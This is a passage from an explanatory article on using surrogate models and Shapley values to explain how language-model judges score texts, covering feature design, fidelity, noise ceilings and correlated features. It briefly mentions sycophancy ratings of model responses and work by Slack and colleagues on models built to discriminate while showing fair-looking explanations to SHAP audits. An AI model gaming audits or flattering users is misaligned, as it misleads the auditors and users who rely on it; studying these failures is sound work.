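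The rater can make mistakes too. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had language models describe scenarios with short yes-or-no features, which they kept non-evaluative so that they would not contain the verdict. In their running example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The feature "late at night" is coded 1, but so is "armed attacker", though the scenario mentions no weapon except the farmer's.

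Someone also has to decide which questions to ask. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) found that GPT-4 could pick the most predictive features in a data set from their names alone, about as well as standard statistical methods that used the data. GPT-4 was choosing from an existing list, but GPT-5.4 had to propose its own features when Arnaudo and colleagues gave it all 200 cover letters and asked what distinguished them. Its features captured 13 of the 16 properties relevant to the job.

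### When the target model rates its own features

The target model's own reading of a story matters, so one option is to have that model rate the features as well. RuleSHAP, a method that combines SHAP with rule extraction, uses features of this kind. This risks circularity, because the judgement may already have influenced the features that are supposed to explain it.

Suppose a model's wrongness scores depend only on the length of the stories and have a variance of 4. Asked how deceitful the characters are, the model gives its wrongness score plus a random error with a variance of 1. The deceit ratings then have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4 with the scores, so a regression on them has

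$$R^2 = \frac{4^2}{4 \times 5} = 0.80$$

The surrogate would reproduce 80% of the variance and credit all of it to deceit, which had no influence on the scores.

A similar problem in educational research is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in language models that graded Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. It used the correlation that remained among the five sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality. For six of the cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call produced all five sub-scores and 0.16 when each had its own call. Separate calls therefore reduce this effect, although the same model still reads the same essay each time.

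A model's ratings of separate criteria don't always match its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports regressions of judges' overall verdicts on their own criterion scores, with R² ranging from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. A low R² means that the criterion scores don't account for the verdict, but a high one is harder to interpret because either may have shaped the other.

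It is safer to have a different model rate the features by answering factual questions, without access to the target's scores, and to have people check a sample of the ratings. Even then, some circularity can remain, because two models with similar training may share an overall impression of a story.

### Features discovered from justifications

Arnaudo and colleagues developed a way to find features without a list of questions. A language model compares two texts, describes in its own words how they differ, and names the stronger text in each respect. A second call groups similar phrases from all the comparisons, so that "clear thesis" and "states its position early" might become one feature. Each pair of texts then gets a value for each feature: 1 if the model cited it in favour of the first text, −1 if in favour of the second, and 0 if the model did not cite it.

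A statistical model works backwards from these entries to a score for every text on every feature. Let Δ be the first text's score on a feature minus the second's, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model assumes

$$P(\text{cited}) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta) + \gamma\big), \qquad P(\text{first text favoured} \mid \text{cited}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta)$$

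The expression log(2 cosh Δ) is a smoothed version of the absolute value of Δ, so a large difference in either direction makes a citation more likely. The constant γ accounts for how readily the language model mentions a feature, and β accounts for a tendency to favour whichever text comes first. If the model seldom cites education when comparing two letters, the letters' education scores are probably close. The method then drops features whose scores are still too uncertain after the comparisons.

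On the cover letters, the method produced 21 features, which together captured all 16 relevant properties. Sixteen of the features each tracked a single property. The procedure cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for asking GPT-5.4 directly.

To link features to verdicts, the researchers changed the task. The judge first chose the better of two essays and then listed the qualities in which the winner was ahead. In the new statistical model, an essay's overall score is the sum of its feature scores, and the probability that the first essay wins is

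$$P(\text{first essay wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k + \beta\Big)$$

where Δₖ is the difference on feature k. The probability that the judge cites a quality rises with the winner's lead on it. If a feature's scores vary widely across essays, the feature contributes a lot to who wins. Four judges from different companies each compared 2,000 pairs from each of two sets of 100 student essays. On the persuasive essays, control of the thesis had almost the same spread for all four judges, from 0.94 to 1.01, while control of individual sentences ranged from 0.82 to 2.11.

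The surrogate predicted verdicts well, but this is weak evidence about the features. On pairs left out of the fitting, it removed 72% to 85% of the squared error of a forecast that gave each essay an even chance. But every essay took part in 40 comparisons, so the left-out pairs contained essays that also appeared in the fitting data. The sum of an essay's feature scores can adjust to that essay's wins and losses, so a model with one overall score per essay and no features should do about as well. Predicting which qualities the judge cites is a better test, and there the surrogate removed only 3% to 23% of the squared error of a forecast based on how often the judge cites each quality.

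Discovering features from a judge's justifications can also miss whatever the judge leaves out. The judges had instructions not to count length in itself as a quality. A judge that favoured long essays anyway would probably cite something else, such as the development of ideas, and the statistical model would attribute the preference to that instead. One can still turn the discovered features into questions, have another model rate every text on them, and train a tree ensemble on the ratings.

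### Embeddings, and a comparison

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. It can capture properties that nobody thought to name, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning, so their Shapley values explain nothing to a reader. Embeddings are more useful as a check on the named features. If a surrogate trained on embeddings reproduces the scores much better than one trained on the named features, the named features are missing something. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) automatically extracts readable concepts from judges' preferences, and lists the trade-off between readability and predictive power as a problem for future work.

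Arnaudo and colleagues compared most of these kinds of features on one task. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to predict which of two replies had done so, for 800 pairs not used in training:

| Features | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed text measures | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Discovered from justifications | 29 | 62.6% |
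| Discovered, reliable ones only | 16 | 62.1% |
| Embedding dimensions | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Proposed by a model without data | 16 | 61.3% |
| Proposed by a model from a sample | 42 | 59.9% |
| Number of words | 1 | 59.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, and each figure has a margin of error of a little over three points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Sixteen readable features did about as well as 3,072 unreadable ones. Word count alone gave two-thirds of the best set's advantage over guessing, which is a reason to include length in any table of features. The outcome was whether a person changed their mind, and the feature sets might rank differently for a language model's scores.

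### Which score to predict

A researcher fits the surrogate to one number per prompt. The simplest choice is the score from a single response. The mean score from several responses is less noisy but takes more calls to the model. If the model's owner provides the probabilities of the possible scores, the researcher can instead compute the expected score from one call by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

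*TrustJudge* (2025) explains why the expected score is better than the most likely one. Suppose a model gives each of two stories a 7 with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives the first an 8 and the second a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 5.8. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the expected score predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. This suggests that the less likely scores carry information about the texts, although agreement with people isn't the same as fidelity.

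Expected scores can be wrong without any warning when a number takes more than one token to write. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored from 0 to 100 and almost always produced a single digit as its first token. A program that read only this token would have recorded 85 as 8. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids the problem because every score is a single digit.

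Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o explained itself before scoring single texts, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The written reasoning largely determines the score before the model gives it, but another run might have produced different reasoning. For models that reason first, the mean score from several complete responses is therefore a better target for the surrogate than the score probabilities from one response.

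A model's verdicts can change between identical runs even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Researchers often use this setting and treat the result as exact. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical comparisons at temperature zero and found that the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On close calls, the rate was around 40%. Verdicts at temperature zero are also the wrong ones to explain if people use the model at a higher temperature.

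A surrogate describes one version of a model with one set of instructions. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a smaller test that reworded the instructions to two OpenAI models without changing their meaning. The answer that a model usually preferred changed in 5 of 20 cases. Scores from different versions or wordings should not go into the same table unless a column shows which version and wording produced each score.

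### Measuring fidelity

To calculate R² for ratings, square the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the target model's score on each test prompt, and average the squares to get the mean squared error. Then divide by the variance of the target's scores on the same prompts and subtract the result from 1:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the target's scores}}$$

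An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative value means it does worse.

Researchers must not use the test prompts to choose the surrogate's features, tune its settings or train it. A large enough tree ensemble can memorise its training scores, including their random errors, and reach an R² near 1 on them while predicting new scores badly. With few prompts, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the prompts into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. The main text of Kwon and colleagues' 2024 paper describes no held-out split for its regressions, so their accuracy on new scenarios could be lower than reported.

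If the target model makes choices instead of giving ratings, the simplest measure of fidelity is accuracy, the share of choices that the surrogate predicts correctly. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If the target model answers "yes" to 85% of dilemmas, always predicting "yes" is 85% accurate, so a surrogate with 90% accuracy makes only a third fewer errors than that baseline.

Accuracy also ignores how confident the surrogate was. Log loss accounts for confidence by averaging −log p, where p is the probability the surrogate gave to the target model's actual choice. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a wrong prediction has a loss of 0.9 if the surrogate gave the actual choice a 40% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. In the example, always predicting an 85% chance of "yes" gives a log loss of 0.42, and a surrogate has to score lower than that.

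### The noise ceiling

No surrogate can predict the random part of the target model's answers. Suppose each story has an average score that the target model would settle on over endless repetitions, and that these averages have a variance of 3 across stories. Single responses vary around them with a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. A surrogate that predicted every average exactly would still miss the random part, and its R² would be

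$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75$$

Averaging n responses per story divides the noise variance by n. The ceiling becomes 3/(3 + 1/n), which is about 0.86 for two responses, 0.92 for four and 0.97 for ten. (In a small test sample, R² can exceed the ceiling by chance.) An R² of 0.69 therefore represents 92% of the explainable variance in a study that uses single responses, but only 71% in one that averages ten.

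To estimate the ceiling, a researcher scores at least some of the prompts several times. The average variance among responses to the same prompt estimates the noise. The variance of the prompts' mean scores, minus the noise that remains in those means, estimates the variance between prompts.

The ceiling depends on the prompts as well as the model. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models rate answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in the ratings was noise, which implies a ceiling of 0.55 for single ratings and 0.83 for means of four. Nearly all the answers were good, so there was little real variation to predict. Sunkavalli's essays differed far more in quality. The variance components in that study imply a variance between essays of about 18,300 and a noise variance of about 1,900 for a typical judge, which gives a ceiling of 0.91 for single scores.

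### Missing features and poor fit

Suppose a surrogate of the story ratings reaches an R² of 0.60 on single responses and the ceiling is 0.75. Noise accounts for 0.25 of the unexplained 0.40. The other 0.15 comes from missing features or from poor fit, where the features contain the information but the surrogate hasn't learned it.

Poor fit and missing features are easy to tell apart when there are only three yes-or-no features. These have eight combinations, and the best possible prediction from them is the average score for each combination. If these averages give an R² of 0.62, poor fit accounts for 0.02 of the shortfall and missing features for 0.13. Adding a feature might then help much more than using a bigger tree ensemble, which could recover at most 0.02.

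*The Granularity Gap* (2026) made this kind of calculation for language models that judged other models' responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gemini 3.0 Pro's verdict on whether a response refused or complied explained 0.314 of the variance in its sycophancy ratings. No function of its refusal ratings could have explained more than 0.354, so nearly all of the unexplained variance came from noise or from things other than refusal.

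With dozens of features, few prompts share the same row, so scores can't be averaged within each row. One can instead train a more flexible model on the same features. If it predicts held-out scores better, the original surrogate had a poor fit. If adding embeddings improves the predictions further, the table probably lacks a feature. Neither test can rule out a still better model or a missing feature. A badly measured feature is also partly missing, because its column holds only some of the relevant information.

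### Keeping related prompts together

Many data sets contain groups of similar prompts. Suppose the 4,000 stories consist of 500 plots in eight versions each. If a researcher splits the stories into training and test sets at random, almost every test story will have other versions of its plot in the training set. The surrogate can then predict the test story's score partly from the scores of those versions.

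Suppose the scores have a variance of 4, of which the features of interest account for 1, differences between plots for 2, and noise for 1. Suppose also that word count and a few other columns identify the plot. A surrogate that learned the average score of each plot could reach an R² close to (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 on a random split. On stories with new plots, it could reach at most about 1/4 = 0.25, and probably less, because what it had learned about the old plots would add errors to its predictions. The attributions would also be less accurate, because word count would get credit for differences between plots.

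The remedy is to assign each plot entirely to either the training set or the test set. Paraphrases of one dilemma should also stay in the same set, as should repeated answers to one prompt. For essays, the split depends on what the surrogate is meant to show. If it only has to describe how a model grades essays on eight known topics, all eight can appear in both sets. If the researcher wants to make a claim about essays in general, some topics should appear only in the test set.

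### What high fidelity can hide

A high overall R² is compatible with complete failure on a small group of prompts. Suppose 3,600 of the stories have scores with a variance of 4, and the surrogate's mean squared error on them is 0.2. In the other 400, the victim consented, the scores have a variance of 1, and the mean squared error is also 1, so R² is zero. If the two groups have the same average score, the overall R² is

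$$1 - \frac{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.92$$

This surrogate fails on cases involving consent, so it can't reliably explain how the model treats consent. Researchers should therefore report fidelity for each group that their conclusions mention. Reporting the average error in points also helps, since R² can be low in a group simply because its scores hardly vary.

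In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied how far fidelity can be trusted, using neural networks that predict numbers. For each data set, he trained a neural network, a linear regression on the true outcomes, and a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. His "linearity score" measures the fidelity of the best linear surrogate as the R² between its predictions and the network's.

One of his data sets contained house prices in California. He trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income and tested them separately on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle group but only 0.29 in the lowest. In the highest group, fidelity was again about 0.65, but the network's own accuracy dropped sharply. As a result, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network there, although it had done much worse than the network in the middle group.

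The network explained 87% of the variance in true medical insurance costs, and the ordinary linear regression explained 78%. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs. Eshbaugh argues that the surrogate missed the part of the network's behaviour that gave the network its advantage. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the ordinary regression. If the network had predicted the correct average cost for every kind of patient, the best line through its predictions would also have been the best line through the true costs. The surrogate had therefore probably also copied systematic errors from the network.

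A surrogate meant to explain a language model's judgements should copy the model's errors, because the aim is to describe the model. The missing 8% is more of a concern, because a surrogate that does little more than count victims could reproduce most of the variance in the ratings and still miss everything that makes the model's judgements different from a victim count.

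## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee

TreeSHAP computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, apart from rounding. The target model's Shapley values may differ from these by an amount that depends on the surrogate's errors, including errors on combinations of features that no story in the data contains.

### From the surrogate to the target model

The target model reads stories and the surrogate reads rows of features, so a comparison needs two functions of the same rows. Let f be the target's average score over all stories with a given row, g the surrogate's prediction for that row, and d = f − g the error. Since f = g + d, additivity gives

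$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(d)$$

The gap between the two attributions is therefore the Shapley value of the error. Suppose the error never exceeds e, in either direction, on any combination of feature values that the calculation uses. For every subset S, the average error then lies between −e and e, so adding feature i can change it by at most 2e. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes, with weights that sum to 1, and so

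$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2e$$

The gap can be as large as 2e. Suppose the target scores every story with serious harm 0.5 points higher than the surrogate predicts, and every other story 0.5 points lower. In the story of the broken arm, with the featureless story as background, harm contributed 3.5 points to the surrogate's prediction. It would contribute 4.5 points to the target's score, a difference of 1 point, which equals 2e.

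If the background were all eight combinations, the difference would be only 0.5, because half of those stories contain harm. In the interventional variant, a feature contributes nothing when the background story and the explained story have the same value for it. The bound for a feature is therefore 2e times the share of background stories in which its value differs from the explained story's.

A researcher also knows the sum of the gaps between the target's attributions and the surrogate's. The target gave the car story a 9 and the surrogate predicted 8.2. If both average 5.0 over the background, the target's attributions sum to 4.0 and the surrogate's to 3.2, so the gaps for deceit, injuries, length and apology must sum to 0.8. They could be 0.8 for deceit and zero for the rest, or 3 for deceit, −2.2 for injuries and zero for the other two. Even a perfect prediction for this story would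 show only that the gaps sum to zero, not that each gap is zero.

### Why R² does not supply the bound

The bound requires the largest error, which R² does not give because it describes an average. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the surrogate's R² is 0.9. The mean squared error is then 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which makes the typical error √0.4, or about 0.63 points. If no error were larger than that, the attributions would be off by at most 1.26 points. But the mean squared error would also be 0.4 if the surrogate were exactly right on 3,900 of the 4,000 stories and wrong by 4 points on the other 100. For those 100, the bound would be 8 points, which is most of the scale.

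R² also measures fit only on the kinds of prompts in the test set. Comparing two stories that differ in ten yes-or-no features involves 1,024 combinations of those features, and only the two found in the stories themselves are certain to exist. The surrogate returns a number for each of the others, but nobody has checked those numbers against the target.

Some of the combinations are impossible. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a feature that is the product of two others. In the stories, this could be the total loss, which is the number of victims times the loss per victim. Interventional values combine the number of victims from one story with the total loss from another, so the total no longer equals the product. No story fits such a row, so the target has no score for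 it and the surrogate has no true attribution to approximate. Kumar and colleagues also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that a SHAP method generates, which made the explanations look fair. A surrogate can also behave differently on unrealistic rows, without being designed to deceive, because its training doesn't control its predictions for them.

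Fidelity can vary greatly with the region in which researchers measure it. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, fitted surrogates around single inputs and measured their typical error on 50,000 artificial inputs nearby. For a neural network that classified wines, LIME's error in the predicted probability was 0.064 in the narrowest neighbourhood and 0.811 in the widest. The error of their own more flexible surrogate was much lower, but it also rose, from 0.008 to 0.203. They refitted both surrogates for each neighbourhood, so the larger errors came from having to approximate the network over a wider region.

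R² is more useful in a factorial design, where the researcher varies the features independently of one another. Mixing two stories then gives a combination that the design also contains. If the background has the same distribution as the test stories, the surrogate's errors obey

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(d)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over stories. To see why, split the error into uncorrelated parts, one for each set of features: the effect of harm alone, the extra effect of harm with intent, and so on. A part that involves k features gives each of them 1/k of its value. The squares of these k shares add up to only 1/k of the part's own square, so the total can't exceed the mean squared error. In the example, the mean squared gaps for all the features together come to at most 0.4, and no single feature's attribution is typically off by more than 0.63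 points. This is still an average, and the attributions for one unusual story could be much further off.

### Correlated features

Suppose harm and intent always occur together in the 4,000 stories, and a story that has both scores 4 points higher than one that has neither. The formulas 4H, 4I and 2H + 2I then fit the scores equally well. For a story with both features, compared with one that has neither, they give these attributions:

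| Surrogate | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| 4H | 4 | 0 |
| 4I | 0 | 4 |
| 2H + 2I | 2 | 2 |

Further testing on stories of the same kind could not show which surrogate matches the target, because the formulas give different results only for accidental harm and harmless intent, and the data contain neither.

Features that almost always occur together cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose the target's scores follow 4H exactly, half the stories contain harm, and intent matches harm in 99% of them. The surrogate 4I is then wrong by 4 points in 1% of the stories. Its mean squared error is 0.16, the variance of the scores is 4, and R² is 0.96. So a surrogate can have excellent fidelity and still attribute the scores entirely to a feature the target ignores.

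A feature can get credit even when it has no correlation with the target's scores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and lists both interventional and conditional SHAP among the methods that credit them. Suppose the target's scores depend on how many deceitful acts a story contains, but the researcher's table has only the story's length and a count of words about deceit. This count equals the number of acts plus one for every 500 words of text, because longer stories use more words of every kind. A good surrogate will subtract the length divided by 500 from the count to recover the number of acts. A story 1,000 words longer than average then gets −2 points for length, even if the target's scores are unrelated to length. The attribution describes the surrogate correctly, but it doesn't show that the language model gives long stories lower scores.

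*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when equally good models order features differently, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model it explains, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. Suppose one training run produces 4H and another produces 4I. A faithful ranking puts harm first for 4H and intent first for 4I, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking has to misdescribe one of the two models or leave the pair unranked.

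The proof takes only a few lines, so its practical importance depends on how often such pairs of models arise. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them when the random seed changed. They also found that the imbalance in credit between correlated features depends on the type of tree ensemble. In gradient boosting, once the first trees have used harm, little error remains for intent to explain. Under simplifying assumptions, the feature that boosting uses first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of an equally informative one, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this is about five times. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

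Their remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average the importance scores. This reduced reversals in the ranking to below 1%, but it reports interchangeable features as ties. For a surrogate explanation, a stable answer can still be wrong. If half of the surrogates are 4H and half are 4I, the average gives harm and intent 2 points each, regardless of which one the target uses. Treating disagreement among the surrogates as a warning is more useful than averaging them. A researcher who sees the disagreement can write stories about accidental harm, get the target's scores for them, and find out which surrogate was right.

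### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional Shapley values avoid the unrealistic mixtures that the interventional calculation can produce. They average only over stories that match the explained story on the features in S:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here X is a random story and x is the explained one. The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose the surrogate is 4H, half of the stories contain harm, half are intentional, and the two features agree in 80% of cases. The average prediction is 2, so for a story with both features there are 2 points to divide. The interventional values are 2 for harm and 0 for intent. For the conditional values, the average prediction is 4 given harm, 3.2 given intent and 4 given both, so

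$$\phi_H = \tfrac12(4-2) + \tfrac12(4-3.2) = 1.4, \qquad \phi_I = \tfrac12(3.2-2) + \tfrac12(4-4) = 0.6$$

Intent gets 0.6 points because it is evidence of harm, although the surrogate never uses it.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes because they say conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. They object that interventional values test the model on inputs that never occur and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

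Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the purpose. Their example for interventional values is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the definition, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how far the prediction falls when the feature moves to its average. The applicant still needs to know this, and changing a feature the lender's model doesn't use would not help.

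Conditional values do better when the model is only a means of studying something else. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because a relevant gene that the lasso had dropped still got credit through its correlation with the genes that remained. But interventional values improved when the researchers replaced the lasso with a regression that spreads weight over correlated features.

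Conditional values can also help an auditor find proxies. A model that doesn't use an applicant's sex may still use features that reveal it, and conditional values can then assign sex some credit for the model's predictions. In data on 25,535 Americans, Chen and colleagues found that conditional values assigned body mass index credit for a linear model's mortality predictions, even though the model did not include it.

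Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because interventional values require unrealistic inputs and conditional values require a model of how the features are related. They also point out that conditional values depend on which columns the researcher lists. In the example above, adding an exact copy of the intent column reduces harm's value from 1.4 to 1.2 and raises intent's total from 0.6 to 0.8, split equally between the two copies, although the surrogate uses neither. Chen and colleagues reply that both kinds of value are meaningful if the user picks the one that fits the question.

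The path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP would assign intent an attribution of zero here, even though it is often described as conditional. As Kumar and colleagues note, it uses only the counts in the trees, which contain no information about features that the trees never test.

A researcher studying a language model is in some ways in the biologist's position, because the surrogate is only one of many models that might fit the data. If harm and intent always occur together, conditional values divide the credit between them. This avoids giving all the credit to the wrong feature, but the division would be the same whether the target responded to harm, to intent or to both. Interventional values from several surrogates are more informative, because they differ when the data don't determine which feature the target responded to. The two kinds of value are identical in a factorial design with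 independent features.

### Attribution is not the effect of a change

An attribution of −0.375 for consent does not mean that the score would be 0.375 points higher without it, though people often read it that way. For a story whose only feature is consent, with the eight equally weighted combinations as the background, consent gets −0.375 even though the surrogate predicts a 2 with or without it. The value comes entirely from comparisons with background stories that contain harm, and this story contains none.

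A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero even though removing it would change the prediction. Suppose an apology lowers the predicted wrongness of an accident by 2 points but raises that of a deliberate act by 2, perhaps because it seems insincere. The story to be explained is a deliberate act followed by an apology, and the baseline is an accident with no apology. The apology contributes −2 if it is added before the accident is changed to a deliberate act, and 2 if it is added afterwards. Its Shapley value is the average of these, which is zero, but removing the apology from the story would lower the prediction by 2 points.

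*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions with both kinds of mismatch. It calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. In the consent-only story, the absence of harm and the absence of intent together guarantee a 2, so consent is irrelevant but still gets a non-zero Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of features, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. A defender can answer that Shapley values are meant to explain how the prediction came to differ from the background average, not what would guarantee it. The proofs are still a good reason not to say that features with high Shapley values "decided" the score.

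A positive Shapley value also does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score further. Kumar and colleagues use the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of f is 0 and f(1) = 2, so the Shapley value at x = 1 is 2. But the score is already at its maximum there, and any change to x would lower it.

This confusion is easy to avoid with a surrogate, because one can change a feature and rerun the surrogate to see how its prediction changes, which takes almost no compute. Finding out whether the target's score would change in the same way requires rewriting the story and scoring it again with the target.

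### The impossibility theorems

The function f(x) = 2x also has an average of 0 and a value of 2 at x = 1, so it has the same Shapley value there as Kumar and colleagues' curve. But raising x increases f and lowers their curve. Someone who sees only the Shapley value cannot tell which function produced it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this point to attribution methods, including SHAP, that are complete and linear. These properties roughly correspond to the efficiency and additivity of Shapley values. The paper proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Suppose a test uses the attributions to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. In the worst case, the probability that it returns "yes" when the output would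 rise, plus the probability that it returns "no" when the output would not rise, is at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

The theorems assume continuous inputs, but yes-or-no features can produce the same ambiguity. In the apology example, the deliberate act gets 2 points and the apology gets zero. A surrogate that ignored apologies and added 2 points for a deliberate act would give the same values, although removing the apology would not change that surrogate's output.

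Defenders reply that the theorems describe the worst case over a large class of models and don't show how often it arises. Linear models are exempt, and a surrogate with weak interactions behaves much like a linear model. Defenders also point out that nobody has to infer a surrogate's behaviour from its attributions, because the surrogate itself is available. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend querying the model repeatedly when the question is specific enough. Attributions can suggest which of a surrogate's thirty features to investigate, and direct queries can then measure what those features do.

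### Linearity and rankings

Critics object most to additivity, the property behind the error bound. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They argue that it suits models whose effects add up but is uninformative for others. When a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its own value. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

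The equal split can be defended, since setting either factor to zero would remove the whole product. SHAP interaction values can supplement it by showing that both main effects are zero and that the entire prediction comes from the combination. Giving up additivity would prevent TreeSHAP from treating each leaf separately.

Li and colleagues extended the objection to rankings. They looked for the set of features that gives the highest prediction when only those features take their values from the explained input, and the lowest when only the remaining features do. They proved that with more than three features, there are always two sets for which no linear attribution method can identify the better one more reliably than guessing. This is because linear methods lose information. With ten features, a linear method compresses the predictions for 1,024 subsets into ten numbers. Li and colleagues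 also showed that ranking features by Shapley value amounts to replacing the model with a linear approximation and finding the best features for that approximation. In a surrogate explanation, the model being replaced is already an approximation of the language model.

Their alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches directly for the best set of features. It starts with every feature half included, repeatedly adjusts the proportions to improve the objective, and ranks the features by their average effect during the search. They tested it on decision trees for nine data sets by adding features in ranked order to see how fast the prediction rose, and removing them to see how fast it fell. On the classification tasks, it clearly beat Shapley values and related methods when adding features and was competitive when removing them.

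This result is weaker evidence against Shapley values than it seems, because TreeGrad-Ranker optimises an objective closely related to the two tests. The tests also measure changes in the tree's prediction, so they don't show which ranking better describes a language model that the tree imitates. Since TreeGrad-Ranker isn't linear, the difference between its scores for the target and the surrogate isn't the score of the error, so the 2e bound doesn't apply. TreeGrad-Ranker is better than Shapley values for finding a small set of features that raises the surrogate's prediction, but worse for dividing that prediction into parts that add up.

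The rounding errors in Linear TreeSHAP are a problem with that algorithm, not with Shapley values. Li and colleagues measured them on trees about 36 to 64 levels deep. Linear TreeSHAP inverts a matrix, which can magnify rounding errors by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. At 20 levels the factor is above 100,000. Standard arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so losing five would rarely matter, and boosted trees six levels deep should be safe. Random forests need more care because their trees often grow without a depth limit.

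### Explaining a model or replacing it

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values give people the explanations they want. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, but Shapley values compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match any outcome anyone expected. A researcher can partly meet this objection by using a single, meaningful background story for the comparison, such as the same sale with the brakes in good order. Misuse is harder to prevent. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

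In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin also disputed the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

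This argument is convincing when the surrogate could replace the language model. If six measurable features reproduce a language model's essay scores almost perfectly, and those scores are good enough to use, a school could grade with the six-feature formula and tell students exactly how it works. The argument is harder to apply in many other cases. The surrogate for the wrongness ratings can't work alone, because someone, or another language model, must first read each story and record whether the harm was deliberate. An outside auditor usually has no say in which model a company uses, so for the auditor the 10% disagreement is a reason to report where the surrogate fails and to test important conclusions on the language model itself.

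## Experiments with constructed dilemmas and cases

An auditor who writes new prompts can avoid the correlations between features found in existing texts. Several research groups have built data sets in which the features vary independently. The models in the experiments below were released between 2023 and 2025, so the findings may not hold for current models.

### Factorial designs

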